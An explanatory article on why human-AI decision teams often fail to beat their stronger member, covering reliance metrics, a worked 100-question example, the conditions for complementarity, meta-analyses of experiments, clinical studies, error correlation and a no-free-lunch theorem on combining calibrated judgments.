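# Why human-AI teams fall short of complementarity: over-reliance, under-reliance, miscommunication and the cost of working together

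## What is human-AI complementarity, and how is a failure to reach it measured?

Human-AI complementarity means that a person and an AI system make better decisions together than either would alone. The hope is that people and machines make different mistakes, so each could catch some of the other's. This matters because AI systems now advise doctors, lenders, judges and recruiters, who usually make the final decision. In experiments, people with AI help usually do better than people without it, but often worse than the AI alone.

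### The setting and the basic terms

In most experiments, a person looks at a case and gives an answer, and an AI system then offers its own answer as advice. The person makes the final decision by keeping or changing the first answer. Psychologists who studied advice between humans called this a judge-advisor system, and *Appropriate Reliance on AI Advice* (Schemmer, Kühl and colleagues, 2023) applied it to AI. In that study, 200 people each judged whether 16 hotel reviews were genuine or fake, first from the text alone and then again after seeing the AI's verdict.

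In the other main design, called concurrent, people see the advice from the start, and there is no record of what they would have answered without it. This design is less common in the field. *From Trust to Appropriate Reliance* (Raees and Papangelis, 2026) found that 20 of the 22 experiments it reviewed asked people to answer before seeing the advice.

*Epistemology Gives a Future to Complementarity in Human-AI Interactions* (Ferrario, Facchini and Durán, 2026) defines complementarity by comparing total error on the same set of cases. A human-AI team achieves it if the team's total error is smaller than both the person's and the AI's. Some papers call this synergy. Augmentation is a weaker result, in which the team beats the person alone, whether or not it beats the AI. The team's answer can differ from both members' answers, as when someone who estimates 40 sees an AI estimate of 60 and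 settles on 50.

This measure is narrow, as Ferrario and colleagues stress. Researchers can apply it only once they know the true answers, so it can't help a doctor decide whose judgment to trust about a current patient. It is also purely relative, so a poor judge and a poor AI can reach complementarity by doing slightly better together than either does alone. A gain of a tenth of a point counts the same as a gain of ten points, however long either took.

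Over-reliance is accepting an AI's advice when it is wrong, especially when the person would have been right alone. Under-reliance is rejecting correct advice and ending with a wrong answer. Appropriate reliance is following advice when it is right and overriding it when it is wrong. Human-factors research, the study of how people operate machines, has older terms for similar ideas. In *Humans and Automation* (1997), Parasuraman and Riley used "misuse" for over-reliance on automation and "disuse" for neglecting automation that would have helped. All of these terms describe behaviour, which is separate from trust, since a person can distrust an adviser and still decide that following the advice is the best option available.

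### A worked example

Suppose a person and an AI each answer the same 100 yes-or-no questions alone, and then the person answers them again with the AI's advice.

| Who is right when working alone | Cases | Team right after advice |
|---|---|---|
| Both | 60 | 60 |
| Only the person | 10 | 4 |
| Only the AI | 20 | 12 |
| Neither | 10 | 0 |
| Total | 100 | 76 |

In the example, the person alone scores 70 and the AI alone scores 80. Someone who always sided with whichever was right when they disagreed would score 90. The person follows the AI's wrong advice in 6 of the 10 cases where only the person was right, and rejects its correct advice in 8 of the 20 cases where only the AI was right. The team therefore scores 76, which is augmentation without complementarity because it beats the person alone but not the AI alone.

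Different mistakes can produce the same score of 76. A person who never followed wrong advice but rejected correct advice on 14 of the 20 cases would get that score, and so would a person who followed wrong advice all 10 times and rejected correct advice only 4 times. These two people need different help. Urging them to follow the AI more often would correct some of the first person's answers, but it would not fix the second person's ten switches to a wrong answer.

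*AI Reliance and Decision Quality* (Schoeffer, Jakubik and colleagues, 2025) makes the same point with a hypothetical AI that is right 70% of the time. People who follow half of its advice, without being able to tell good advice from bad, are right 50% of the time. Two different changes to the interface could each raise their accuracy to 60%. With the first, people follow only 30% of the advice, but all the advice they follow is correct. With the second, they follow 90% of it and are wrong every time they overrule the AI. The two changes look equally good if accuracy is the only measure.

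Small samples can also mislead, because a person working with an AI may outscore it by luck. Suppose an AI gets seven of ten cases right, and a person follows seven of its recommendations, chosen at random, and overrides the other three. Schoeffer and colleagues calculate an 18.3% chance that the final score beats the AI's.

### Measuring the two failures separately

Schemmer and colleagues proposed two ratios for cases where the person and the AI disagree. Relative AI reliance is how often the person switched to the right answer when they began wrong and the AI was right. Relative self-reliance is how often the person kept the right answer when they began right and the AI was wrong. Perfect judgment would put both at 100%. In the worked example, relative AI reliance is 60% (12 of 20) and relative self-reliance is 40% (4 of 10).

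In the hotel-review experiment, people who saw the AI's verdict without any explanation switched to correct advice in 29.6% of the relevant cases and kept their own correct answers in 71.9%. Their accuracy was 55.5% before the advice and 53.9% after it, a difference too small to be statistically significant. From accuracy alone the advice seems to have done next to nothing. The ratios show that it offered a good deal of help, and that people turned down about seven in ten of the chances to be corrected. (The researchers had picked the reviews so that the AI, normally 86% accurate, was right on only half of them, which gave them plenty of wrong advice to study.)

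Both ratios leave out the cases where the person's first answer and the AI's advice agree. If a person says "fake", the AI says "fake" and the person sticks with "fake", nobody can tell whether the person relied on the AI, a limit that *Biased Minds Meet Biased AI* (2025) also notes. Many studies still count these cases. Raees and Papangelis found that 10 of their 22 studies used what they call the traditional view, which treats accepting wrong advice as over-reliance even if the person had already made the same mistake. In the worked example, this gives 16 cases of over-reliance instead of 6. The traditional view also counts every correct final answer as appropriate reliance, so the rate of appropriate reliance in the example is 76%, the same as the accuracy.

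An overall score of this kind can rise without any improvement in people's judgment. In a November 2026 experiment reported in *When Modalities (Dis)Agree* (2026), adding written explanations to the AI's advice raised overall appropriate reliance by 2.1 percentage points in one comparison and 3.8 in another. But the effect of the explanations on how often people followed the advice did not differ measurably between correct and incorrect advice. People overrode wrong advice 40.0% of the time without explanations and 37.7% with them, a difference that could be due to chance. If an AI is right more often than not, simply following its advice more often will raise such a score.

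Schemmer and colleagues concede that asking people for a first answer may lead them to anchor on it, which could account for part of the low switching rate they observed. Asking for a first answer also differs from practice in many workplaces, where people see the advice first. This is one reason Schoeffer and colleagues built their framework on the concurrent design.

A deeper objection to counting errors case by case is that the count uses hindsight. In the worked example, the person and the AI disagree on 30 cases, and the AI is wrong on 10 of them. If nothing the person can see distinguishes those 10, the best policy is to follow the AI on all 30 and score 80. A case-by-case count would still record ten instances of over-reliance, even though the person could not have done better.

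Guo, Wu and colleagues (2024), in *A Decision Theoretic Framework for Measuring AI Reliance*, argue that counting reliance errors case by case produces contradictions in published work. A team that scores between the person and the AI appears to have relied on the AI too little, yet in the case-by-case count, accepting wrong advice is often the main source of loss. The paper instead proposes measuring reliance as the share of disagreements in which the person sides with the AI, and comparing it with the share that a perfectly rational decision-maker would choose given the same information. Guo and colleagues then divide the lost score into the part that comes from siding with the AI too often or too rarely and the part that comes from siding with it on the wrong cases, which they call discrimination loss.

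The person in the worked example sides with the AI in 18 of 30 disagreements. Someone who could tell all the cases apart would side with it in 20 and score 90, so the amount of reliance is nearly right. Siding with the AI in the best 18 cases would have scored 88. Of the 14 points by which the team falls short of 90, only 2 come from how often the person follows the AI, and 12 come from following it in the wrong cases.

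Labels that describe a person's overall tendency can even contradict each other. By Guo and colleagues' definition, this person under-relies, since 18 is less than 20. Schoeffer and colleagues suggest using the term over-reliance when the share of all advice a person follows exceeds the AI's accuracy. This person ends up with the AI's answer in 88 of 100 cases, and the AI is 80% accurate, so by that definition the person over-relies. Both calculations are correct, so a report that participants "over-relied" means almost nothing without the definition. It is much safer to report the raw counts for each kind of disagreement.

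### The condition for beating the AI

The worked example generalises easily. Let *b* be the share of cases both members get right alone, *h* the share only the human gets right, and *a* the share only the AI gets right. Let *o* be the share of human-only-right cases the team loses by following wrong advice, and *u* the share of AI-only-right cases it loses by rejecting correct advice. Then:

- AI alone = *b* + *a*
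- Team = *b* + *h*(1 − *o*) + *a*(1 − *u*)
- Team minus AI = *h*(1 − *o*) − *a* × *u*

So the team beats the AI only if *h*(1 − *o*) is greater than *a* × *u*. In other words, the person has to correct more of the AI's mistakes than they introduce by rejecting its good advice. In the example, the person corrects 4 and introduces 8, so the team scores 76 and the AI alone scores 80. The condition for augmentation is that *a*(1 − *u*) is greater than *h* × *o*, which the example meets, with 12 against 6.

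The first condition is hard to meet when the AI is the stronger member. If the person in the example still rejects 8 pieces of good advice, they must keep at least 9 of their own 10 correct answers for the team to outperform the AI.

All of this assumes that answers do not change when both members agree. Schemmer and colleagues stated the same inequality in 2023 using their two ratios (1 − *u* and 1 − *o*), with the same assumption in a footnote. Schoeffer and colleagues arrived at it from the concurrent design, where it means that correct overrides must outnumber wrong ones.

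*When Do Humans and Machines Truly Complement Each Other?* (Campagner, Cabitza and Crupi, October 2026) gives the most complete treatment so far of complementarity in yes-or-no decisions. It represents each case with three digits, for the person's first answer, the AI's answer and the final answer, with 1 for right and 0 for wrong. Its central condition, Human Correction, is that 101 occurs more often than 010. The frequency of 101 is *h*(1 − *o*) and that of 010 is *a* × *u*, so this is the inequality above in different notation. It means that the person must be right more than half the time when they overrule the AI. In the worked example, they are right in 4 of 12 overrides.

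Algorithmic Correction, the mirror image of Human Correction, corresponds to the condition for augmentation. Campagner and colleagues prove that if the team keeps every answer on which the human and the AI agree, it achieves synergy exactly when both conditions hold. When the AI is more accurate than the human, Human Correction alone is enough, because a team that outperforms the AI also outperforms the human.

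The paper's main addition is a version that drops the assumption about agreement, because people sometimes abandon an answer that both they and the AI had right (110) or find the right answer after both had it wrong (001). The team then beats the AI if 101 cases outnumber 010 cases by more than 110 cases outnumber 001 cases. It beats the person if 011 cases outnumber 100 cases by more than that same margin.

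They also show that appropriate reliance, defined as accepting most right advice and resisting most wrong advice, does not guarantee synergy. If the person in the worked example keeps 6 of their 10 correct answers instead of 4, they meet both conditions, but the team scores 78, which is still below the AI's score.

Campagner and colleagues tested the conditions on seven sets of real decisions by clinicians, who made a diagnosis, saw advice from a real or simulated AI, and then made a final decision. The last two columns below show *o* and *u*, calculated from the study's published counts.

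| Task | Clinicians alone | AI alone | Together | Own correct answers lost to wrong advice | Correct advice rejected |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Knee MRI | 76% | 80% | 77% | 9% | 84% |
| Heart tracings (ECG) | 59% | 70% | 66% | 14% | 59% |
| Endoscopy, bleeding | 73% | 83% | 78% | 15% | 63% |
| Endoscopy, inflammatory lesions | 78% | 81% | 80% | 15% | 66% |
| Endoscopy, ulcerative colitis | 83% | 80% | 84% | 22% | 66% |
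| Endoscopy, colorectal lesions | 77% | 73% | 80% | 36% | 23% |
| Spinal X-rays | 79% | 78% | 88% | 10% | 19% |

In the last three rows, the team did better than either the human or the AI alone. In the ulcerative colitis study, it did so even though clinicians rejected two-thirds of the correct advice they needed, so appropriate reliance is not necessary for synergy either. The X-ray readers violated the agreement assumption in both directions. Out of 288 decisions, their final answer was wrong in 16 cases where they and the AI had both been right, and right in 10 cases where both had been wrong. Their corrections in other cases more than made up for this net loss of six correct answers.

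In the other four studies the AI was the stronger member and Human Correction failed. The counts best fit under-reliance, the other side of the inequality, because clinicians who started out wrong turned down 59% to 84% of the AI's correct advice. Campagner and colleagues instead describe a "dominance trap", in which a strong AI gradually makes people less likely to correct it. But the clinicians gave up only 9% to 15% of their own correct answers when the AI contradicted them, so they were still correcting it most of the time. Some of the under-reliance may come from the experimental design, since every clinician had committed to a diagnosis before the AI offered one.

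## How often do human-AI teams beat their better member?

In three of the seven clinical studies in the table above, clinicians and AI together did better than either alone. The proportion is similar across a much larger set of experiments. *When Are Combinations of Humans and AI Useful?* (Vaccaro, Almaatouq and Malone, 2024) covers 370 comparisons from 106 experiments published between January 2020 and June 2023. Of these comparisons, 315 come from decision tasks scored on accuracy, and the team outscored its better member in 140 of them, or 44%.

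### The 2024 meta-analysis

A meta-analysis pools many experiments to estimate an average effect. Vaccaro and colleagues searched three databases, found 5,126 papers and kept the 74 that reported how well people and AI performed, both separately and together. The 106 experiments produced 370 results because many of them tested several kinds of AI advice or used several measures of success.

The experiments used different scales, so the researchers converted every result to Hedges' *g*, the difference between two average scores divided by the standard deviation, with a correction for small samples. The standard deviation measures how much scores vary between participants. If it is ten points, a *g* of −0.23 means the team's average score was 2.3 points below the score it is compared with. By convention, 0.2 is a small effect, 0.5 medium and 0.8 large.

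On average, teams scored −0.23 compared with the better of their two members (95% confidence interval −0.39 to −0.07) and 0.64 compared with people alone (0.53 to 0.74). So the typical experiment found augmentation without complementarity. In MIT Sloan's press release *Humans and AI* (2024), Vaccaro concluded that it is sometimes better to leave a task entirely to people or entirely to AI.

### Which teams gained and which lost

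The averages differ a great deal between types of experiment. The table compares each group of teams with their better member.

| Type of experiment | Results | *g* | 95% interval |
|---|---|---|---|
| AI stronger alone | 249 | −0.54 | −0.71 to −0.37 |
| People stronger alone | 121 | 0.46 | 0.28 to 0.65 |
| Decision tasks | 336 | −0.27 | −0.44 to −0.10 |
| Creation tasks | 34 | 0.19 | −0.09 to 0.48 |
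| AI explained its answer | 142 | −0.25 | −0.43 to −0.06 |
| No explanation | 228 | −0.21 | −0.41 to −0.01 |
| AI displayed its confidence | 101 | −0.12 | −0.31 to 0.07 |
| No confidence displayed | 269 | −0.29 | −0.50 to −0.08 |
| Work divided in advance | 4 | 0.22 | −0.42 to 0.87 |
| Work not divided | 366 | −0.24 | −0.40 to −0.08 |

Results differed most by which member was better at the task to begin with. Teams gained when it was the human and lost when it was the AI. Since the AI was stronger in two-thirds of the results, the overall average partly reflects which tasks researchers chose. If the two groups were weighted equally, the average would be −0.04.

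Vaccaro and colleagues suggest that people who are better than the AI at a task are also better at knowing when to trust it. That may be true, but the pattern could arise without it. In more than 95% of the systems, a person made the final decision after receiving the AI's input. If that person is better than the AI, any net improvement is complementarity, but if the AI is better, the person has to improve by more than the difference between them. Teams with a stronger AI improved more on people working alone (0.74) than teams with a weaker AI did (0.40), but not enough to match the AI.

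In decision tasks, people choose from a set of options or give a number, while in creation tasks they make something open-ended, such as a text or an image. The difference in results between the two is harder to interpret because, although it is statistically significant, the gain for creation tasks could itself be due to chance. Vaccaro and colleagues think creative work suits teams because it mixes human insight with routine filling-in that AI can do well.

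Teams may also have done better on creation tasks just because the AI was weaker. On those tasks, teams beat the AI alone by 1.07 and people alone by only 0.52, which suggests that the AI was usually the weaker member. On decision tasks, teams beat the AI alone by only 0.22 and people alone by 0.65, which suggests the opposite. The researchers tested each factor in a separate analysis, so their results don't rule out this explanation.

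The same problem affects an apparent improvement over time. The teams' average result against their better member rose from −0.56 in 2020 and −0.47 in 2021 to 0.01 in 2022 and 0.11 in 2023. But from 2020 to 2022 the teams' lead over people alone barely changed, while their result against the AI alone rose from −0.21 to 0.82. Later experiments could produce this pattern by using tasks at which the AI was weaker relative to people, even if people had become no better at working with it.

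Neither explanations nor displayed confidence made a significant difference. Vaccaro and colleagues conclude that researchers may want to spend less time on them and more on how people and AI divide the work. Only three of the experiments divided it in advance:

- Lee and colleagues (2021) had physical therapists give feedback to an AI, which then assessed the patient. The combination was 93% accurate, against 75% for the therapists and 87% for the AI.
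- Hemmer and colleagues (2023) had an AI classify an image only when it was more confident than it expected a person to be, and pass the other images to a person. The combination was 84% accurate, against 67% for people and 75% for the AI.
- Lai and colleagues (2022) had people edit summaries that an AI had written. The edited summaries scored 5.5 out of 7, which was better than the AI's (4.7) but worse than those people wrote alone (5.8).

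Three experiments are far too few to establish that dividing the work helps. The summary-writing result seems to conflict with MIT Sloan's press release, which lists summarising social media posts among the tasks where teams often did better.

### Hotel reviews and birds

Vaccaro and colleagues illustrate the importance of relative skill with two tasks from *Improving Human-AI Collaboration With Descriptions of AI Behavior* (Cabrera, Perer and Hong, 2023). When people judged whether hotel reviews were genuine, they were 55% accurate alone, the AI was 73% accurate, and the team reached 69%. When people identified birds from photographs, they were 81% accurate alone, the AI was again 73% accurate, and the team reached 90%. Both tasks used the same interface and participant pool, so the comparison seems to show that teams beat their better member when that member is the person.

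Cabrera and colleagues recruited 225 online workers, about 25 for each version of each task, and gave each person 30 items. Some worked alone, some saw the AI's answers, and a third group also saw warnings about the kinds of items the AI often got wrong, such as two similar species of woodpecker. The AI was simulated, and its scripted answers were right on 19 of 20 ordinary items but on only 3 of the 10 items chosen as its weak spots. The researchers told participants it was 90% accurate.

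The team scores of 69% and 90% appear to come from the group that saw warnings about where the AI was likely to fail. Cabrera and colleagues report that this group beat people working alone on both tasks, by about 14 points on reviews and 8 on birds, and that it achieved complementarity on birds. Without the warnings, the AI's answers did not significantly improve overall accuracy on either task. On the woodpeckers, people who saw only the AI's answers did worse than people who had no AI. They followed its bad advice even though people were better than the AI at identifying birds.

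In the hotel review task, people who saw the warnings did not become more accurate on the reviews the warnings described. They improved mainly by following the AI more often on the other reviews, where it was nearly always right.

A third task in the same study, classifying satellite images, doesn't fit the simple rule. People were about 90% accurate alone, which left little room to improve, while the AI was 73% accurate. Neither version of the AI's help significantly changed people's overall accuracy. The two tasks in the example also differ in the number of possible answers as well as in human skill, since the reviews had two possible answers and the birds had ten. In the meta-analysis, teams averaged −0.53 on tasks with two possible answers and 0.11 on tasks with several categories.

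### How much weight the average can bear

The average of −0.23 is a poor guide to how a particular team will perform. Vaccaro and colleagues estimate that 97.7% of the variation between results reflects real differences between the experiments rather than sampling error. The true effects have a standard deviation of about 1.1, nearly five times the size of the average. If they follow a bell curve, 95% of them lie between roughly −2.4 and 1.9, and about four in ten are above zero, which is consistent with the 44% of accuracy results in which the team beat its better member.

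The average is fairly stable, staying between −0.28 and −0.19 when any single result, experiment or paper is left out. The researchers found no sign that journals had favoured studies in which teams beat their better member. But they did find signs that journals had favoured studies in which teams beat people working alone, so the 0.64 improvement over people alone may be too high.

A bigger concern is that the experiments may not represent real work well. Nine in ten results come from decision tasks, usually with the person and the AI each making the whole decision. The meta-analysis also had to leave out tasks that a person or an AI could not do alone, which may be where working together helps most. *Fostering human learning is crucial for boosting human–AI synergy* (2025) argues that the pessimistic conclusion comes from paying too little attention to whether people can learn while working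 with the AI.

The AI systems are also old. Most were not generative AI, the kind that produces text or images, and some were simple statistical models. Another 65 results came from simulated AI like the one in the bird experiment. Teams with deep learning models, which include most modern AI, almost matched their better member (−0.02), while those with simpler models fell well short (−0.59). But here too, both groups outperformed people alone by nearly the same amount, so the difference may reflect how well each AI performed compared with people.

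Comparing teams with their better member is also a very demanding test, because the better member is picked separately for each experiment after the results are known. Teams show the average loss of 0.23 only on this test. The supplement to the meta-analysis also compares teams with the AI alone in every experiment, including those where people were stronger. Teams scored 0.30 higher on average (−0.03 to 0.62), which isn't a loss but isn't clearly different from zero either. Replacing every team with its AI would therefore not have improved the average result, and replacing every team with people alone would have made it worse.

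A hospital has to guess whether its doctors or its AI perform better unless it has tested both on the same cases. Even then, picking the higher of the two measured averages tends to favour whichever was lucky in that sample, which makes the baseline slightly too hard to beat when the two are close. Vaccaro and colleagues defend the comparison by arguing that if a team is no better than its best member, people would simply use that member. Ferrario and colleagues would treat it as one piece of evidence that a way of making decisions is reliable, not as the standard for judging every team.

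In the *Peer Review Information* published by Nature Human Behaviour, one reviewer argued that on many tasks either people or AI are clearly better on average, so combining them is unlikely to raise the average further. In the reviewer's view, people stay involved in high-stakes work to catch rare but serious errors. Even an error rate of 0.1% can cripple a software system, but it barely affects average performance.

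The authors answered the first point by listing five papers that had found complementarity. For the second, they added a recommendation to use measures that weight errors by how much harm they do. This is sensible advice for future experiments, but it does not change the data they had. In the meta-analysis, a team that scored slightly below the AI but prevented the AI's most dangerous mistakes would still count as a failure.

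Another reviewer objected to the phrase "weak synergy" for teams that beat people alone. The reviewer pointed out that Google and Word also improve on what people can do without them, and that synergy should benefit both sides. The paper now uses the term "human augmentation" instead. A third reviewer asked for separate results according to which member was stronger. The added results, −0.53 when the AI was stronger and 0.39 when people were, agree closely with the main analysis.

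The first version of the paper covered only 25 papers. It also included the authors' own experiments on writing web-page code with GPT-3, an early large language model (LLM), but they dropped the experiments after a reviewer found them unconvincing. The published paper therefore has little on whether teams do better with generative AI.

### Does the pattern hold for generative AI?

Vaccaro, Almaatouq and Malone (2026), in *AutoAnalysis*, repeated the analysis for generative AI alone, using 1,955 results from 420 papers, almost none of which were in the earlier study. On average, teams beat people alone by 0.53 (0.45 to 0.61) and fell short of their better member by 0.35 (−0.52 to −0.18). The interval for the shortfall overlaps with the one from 2024, so this isn't good evidence that teams have become worse. But the apparent improvement between 2020 and 2023 did not continue into the newer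 studies.

The figure of −0.35 is based on only 171 results, from the 54 of 451 experiments that measured how well the AI did alone. Removing eight outlying experiments reduces the shortfall to 0.20, which is still statistically significant. Most studies of generative AI did not measure how well the AI did alone, so they cannot show whether people made its work better or worse.

Some findings about what helps have changed. Compared with both people alone and the better member, teams that divided the work did better than teams that didn't, which supports a 2024 suggestion with far more data. Explanations were now associated with a larger improvement over people alone. Working alone, AI outperformed people mainly on decision tasks, while the two performed about equally well on creation tasks. The researchers describe all these comparisons as exploratory because experiments that divide the work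 may differ from the others in many ways.

AI agents carried out nearly the whole review, from searching for papers to extracting the numbers. The authors checked 30 papers at each stage, and a second AI system from a different company checked another 30. The second system agreed with 90% of the decisions based on titles and abstracts and 83% of those based on full papers, and it found no wrong numbers among the results it checked. These checks were small, and different AI systems may make the same mistakes. The review also includes only peer-reviewed papers, so many of the AI systems it covers are probably well behind those in use at the end of 2026.

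Reviews of human-AI collaboration in medicine settle very little. *Human–large language model collaboration in clinical medicine* (Wang, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) found only ten eligible studies of clinicians working with LLMs, two of which had poolable results on diagnostic or interpretive accuracy. Clinicians with an LLM were 1.59 times as likely to be right, but the confidence interval ran from 0.08 to 32.74, so the result is consistent with either a large loss or a large gain in accuracy. Where studies also tested the LLM alone, the team did not always beat it. *Human-AI Collaboration in Healthcare* reviewed 140 studies of all kinds of AI and found that most reported benefits. However, the studies defined effectiveness inconsistently and usually measured performance on short tasks instead of patient outcomes.

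Results look better in some studies where no single person makes the final decision. Max Planck Society's *Human–AI collectives make the most accurate medical diagnoses* describes research that combined diagnoses from several people and several AI systems. Mixed groups were the most accurate, and adding even one AI to a group of people, or one person to a group of AIs, substantially improved the result. People often knew the right diagnosis when the AI failed. This suggests that people and AI together often have the knowledge needed for complementarity, even if a single person with an AI adviser fails to use it.

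Ju and Aral (2025), in *Collaborating with AI Agents*, studied open-ended work by having teams make ads, which they then ran online. Human-AI teams wrote better text than teams of two people but made marginally worse images, and the finished ads performed about equally well. An overall score can therefore hide a gain on one part of a job and a loss on another. Because the study compared human-AI teams with pairs of people, it does not show how they would have done against an AI making the ads alone.

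The clearest exception to the average comes from conversations with LLMs. Riedl and Weidmann (2026), in *Quantifying Human-AI Synergy*, analysed data from 667 people who answered multiple-choice questions in mathematics, physics and moral reasoning, first alone and then while chatting with one of two models. Working alone, people got 55.5% of answers right, GPT-4o (an OpenAI model from 2024) got 71%, and the much smaller Llama-3.1-8B got 39%. People working with GPT-4o did better than GPT-4o alone, and people working with Llama did better than people alone, so both kinds of team beat their better member.

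People also improved on questions the AI could not answer alone, so copying its answers can't explain all of the improvement. Riedl and Weidmann estimate that people with GPT-4o went from a wrong answer to a right one on 29% of questions and from right to wrong on 8.6%. Everyone worked alone first, so practice could have contributed, but an analysis that accounted for learning and fatigue gave much the same result.

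Riedl and Weidmann then applied their method to an experiment by Bansal and colleagues (2021) with 1,621 participants, some of whom received fixed AI advice and explanations but could not reply. Those teams had also beaten both members on average, but on every question the AI got wrong, people with its advice did worse than people without it. Riedl and Weidmann also examined whether the teams' advantage would carry over to new questions of the same type, and found that it would for judging the sentiment of texts but not for logical reasoning.

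This makes conversation a plausible reason for the better results with LLMs, since people can ask for a missing step or question an answer that looks wrong. The two experiments don't prove this, because they also used different tasks, AI systems and participants, and nobody in either was randomly assigned to talk to the AI instead of just reading its advice.

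## How much could a team gain if every answer were taken from whoever was right?

A team may fail to beat its better member because there was little to gain from combining their answers, or because it settled on wrong answers when one member had the right ones. The team in the 100-question example had the second problem. It scored 76, while the AI alone scored 80 and always siding with whoever was right would have scored 90. If the person had been right only where the AI was also right, even perfect judgment about when to follow the AI's advice could not have raised the team's score above 80.

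A team that chooses between its members' two answers can beat its better member's score by at most the smaller of *h*, the share of cases only the human gets right, and *a*, the share only the AI gets right. In the experiment by Bansal and colleagues, participants received fixed advice with explanations, and Riedl and Weidmann calculate that they achieved only 21% to 38% of this maximum gain.

### Complementarity potential and its two sources

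*Complementarity in human-AI collaboration* (Hemmer, Schemmer and colleagues, 2025) defines complementarity potential as the gap between the better member's results and a perfect score, and divides it into two parts. The inherent part is what a team could gain by taking the better of the two answers in every case. The collaborative part is what it could gain only by finding answers that neither member had. For example, if a radiologist suspects a malignant tumour and an AI finds no cancer, they might compare their evidence and correctly diagnose a benign tumour.

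Suppose an AI gets 13 of 25 decisions wrong, a person gets 15 wrong, and both are wrong on 5. The team could improve on the AI, the better of the two, by up to 13 decisions. Of these, 8 are inherent potential, because the person got them right, and 5 are collaborative potential, because both got them wrong. If the team ends up with 9 errors, it has realised 4 of the 13. In the paper's version of the example, that 4 is a net gain: the team keeps three of the person's correct answers, solves three cases that both had missed, and gets two wrong that the AI had right.

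Hemmer and colleagues trace complementarity potential to two sources, each of which can affect both parts of that potential. The human and the AI may have different information, as when a doctor has talked to the patient and the AI has only the scan. They may also differ in ability, so that they process the same image differently.

The researchers tested the effect of information by asking 101 people to estimate the prices of 15 houses. The AI, a fairly simple statistical model, knew each house's address, size and number of rooms. Everyone saw the same facts, and about half also saw a photo of the house, which the AI did not have. Each person made an estimate, saw the AI's, and then gave a final one. The table shows average amounts per house.

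| | Without photo | With photo |
|---|---|---|
| Error of people alone | $251,282 | $200,510 |
| Error of AI alone | $163,080 | $163,080 |
| Error of people with AI | $160,095 | $148,009 |
| Gain available from always taking the closer estimate | $42,995 | $61,970 |
| Part of that gain realised | $14,468 | $27,860 |
| Net loss from other changes to the AI's estimates | $11,483 | $12,789 |
| Final improvement on the AI | $2,985 | $15,071 |

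The photo increased the available gain by 44%, and people used a larger share of it, 45% instead of 34%. Only the group with the photo beat the AI by a statistically significant margin. More than half of the available gain still went unused, and people offset much of their improvement on some estimates by moving others further from the true price. The photo's value depended on the AI not having it, so an AI that could read photos would probably remove part of the advantage.

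In a second experiment, which varied ability, 144 people sorted 15 distorted photographs into 16 categories with help from one of two AIs. Each AI got 4 of the 15 wrong, but the researchers had trained one of them to do well on images that people find difficult. The average participant could have corrected only about one of the ordinary AI's mistakes, but 3.7 of the specially trained AI's. People realised 58% of the available gain with the ordinary AI and 89% with the specially trained one. The teams' error rates were 24.7% and 14.6% respectively, compared with 26.7% for either AI alone.

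People can evidently use a large potential when they have one. It is less clear whether training an AI this way is worthwhile. The researchers had picked 15 images on which the two AIs scored the same, but on the full set of test images the specially trained AI got 33.8% wrong, against 26.7% for the ordinary one. People also replaced more of the specially trained AI's correct answers with wrong ones, a net loss of about 1.5 images in 15, compared with 0.3 for the ordinary AI.

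### Why shared mistakes leave less to gain

The potential depends on how often the two members fail on the same cases. Let *e* be the AI's error rate, *f* the person's, and *r* the correlation between their errors, which is 0 if the errors are unrelated and rises as they coincide more often. The share of human-only-right cases is then:

*h* = *e*(1 − *f*) − *r* × √(*e*(1 − *e*) × *f*(1 − *f*))

If an AI is right 80% of the time and a person is right 70% of the time, the person could correct the AI in 14% − *r* × 18.3% of cases, where *r* is the correlation between their errors. If their errors are unrelated, that is 14 of every 100 cases. The worked example has 10 such cases, which corresponds to a correlation of about 0.22. With the same accuracies, the number falls to about 7 at a correlation of 0.4, 3 at 0.6 and zero at about 0.76.

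Steyvers, Tejeda and colleagues (2022), in *Bayesian modeling of human–AI complementarity*, measured how alike people and image classifiers are. They distorted 1,200 photographs to four different degrees and had 145 people and five AI systems sort them into 16 categories. A statistical model then combined the answers of two people, two AI systems, or one of each, taking account of how confident each was. The correlation between the members' underlying scores was about 0.4 for a person and an AI, about 0.7 for two people, and between 0.65 and 0.75 for two AI systems. (This measures how closely the scores for each category move together, so it isn't the same number as *r* above.)

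A second opinion is therefore worth more when one judge is a person and the other is an AI. But Steyvers and colleagues found that a mixed pair beat both a pair of people and a pair of AI systems only when the person and the AI were fairly close in accuracy. If their scores were less correlated, a mixed pair could win with a larger gap in accuracy, but even uncorrelated scores would not remove the limit, because a much weaker member has few correct answers to add. Steyvers and colleagues conclude that AI advice should be accurate and as independent as possible of the human's judgment.

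*When Can Human-AI Teams Outperform Individuals?* (2026) proves that when the two members' errors are correlated above a critical level, no way of combining their answers achieves complementarity. *Robust Human-AI Complementarity under Uncertainty* (2026) also derives conditions on this correlation and finds that current models do not naturally meet them on forecasting questions. Prompts designed to make a model err in the opposite direction from people had little effect.

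### Why no fixed rule can guarantee a gain

Even when a team has plenty to gain, someone has to decide whom to believe in each case. In *A No Free Lunch Theorem for Human-AI Collaboration*, Peng, Garg and Kleinberg (2025) prove that almost any rule for deciding can backfire, including following whoever is more confident, even if both members are calibrated. Being calibrated means, for example, that 60% of the cases to which a member gives a 60% chance of "yes" turn out to be "yes".

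The theorem covers any fixed rule that takes two calibrated probabilities and returns a yes or a no. Unless the rule practically always follows the same member, there will be some set of cases on which it does worse than the weaker member alone. The construction in their proof yields a small example with 24 questions:

| Questions | True answer | Person's estimate of "yes" | AI's estimate of "yes" | Average |
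|---|---|---|---|---|
| 3 | Yes | 60% | 30% | 45% |
| 2 | No | 60% | 0% | 30% |
| 7 | No | 0% | 30% | 15% |
| 3 | Yes | 30% | 60% | 45% |
| 2 | No | 0% | 60% | 30% |
| 7 | No | 30% | 0% | 15% |

Both members are perfectly calibrated. The person puts the chance of "yes" at 60% on five questions, and three of those answers are "yes." The person puts it at 30% on ten, where three are "yes," and at 0% on nine, where none are. The AI's record is the same. If each answers "yes" whenever their own estimate is above 50%, each gets 19 of the 24 right. Averaging the two estimates gets only 18 right, and so does following whichever estimate is further from 50%.

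Both rules answer "no" on the six questions where one member's estimate is 60% and the other's is 30%, but the true answer to all six is "yes". Knowing that both members are well calibrated doesn't help predict this, because calibration describes each member separately, not how often the answer is "yes" when one estimates 60% and the other 30%. A rule that answers "yes" in these cases would fail on other sets of questions, where the members are equally well calibrated but the true answer in every such case is "no".

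The theorem only rules out a guarantee, so a rule could still beat both members on many real tasks. It also allows one safe form of teamwork, in which one member makes every decision except where the other is completely certain. A 95% estimate isn't enough, because even a calibrated 95% can be badly wrong in the cases where the other member disagrees.

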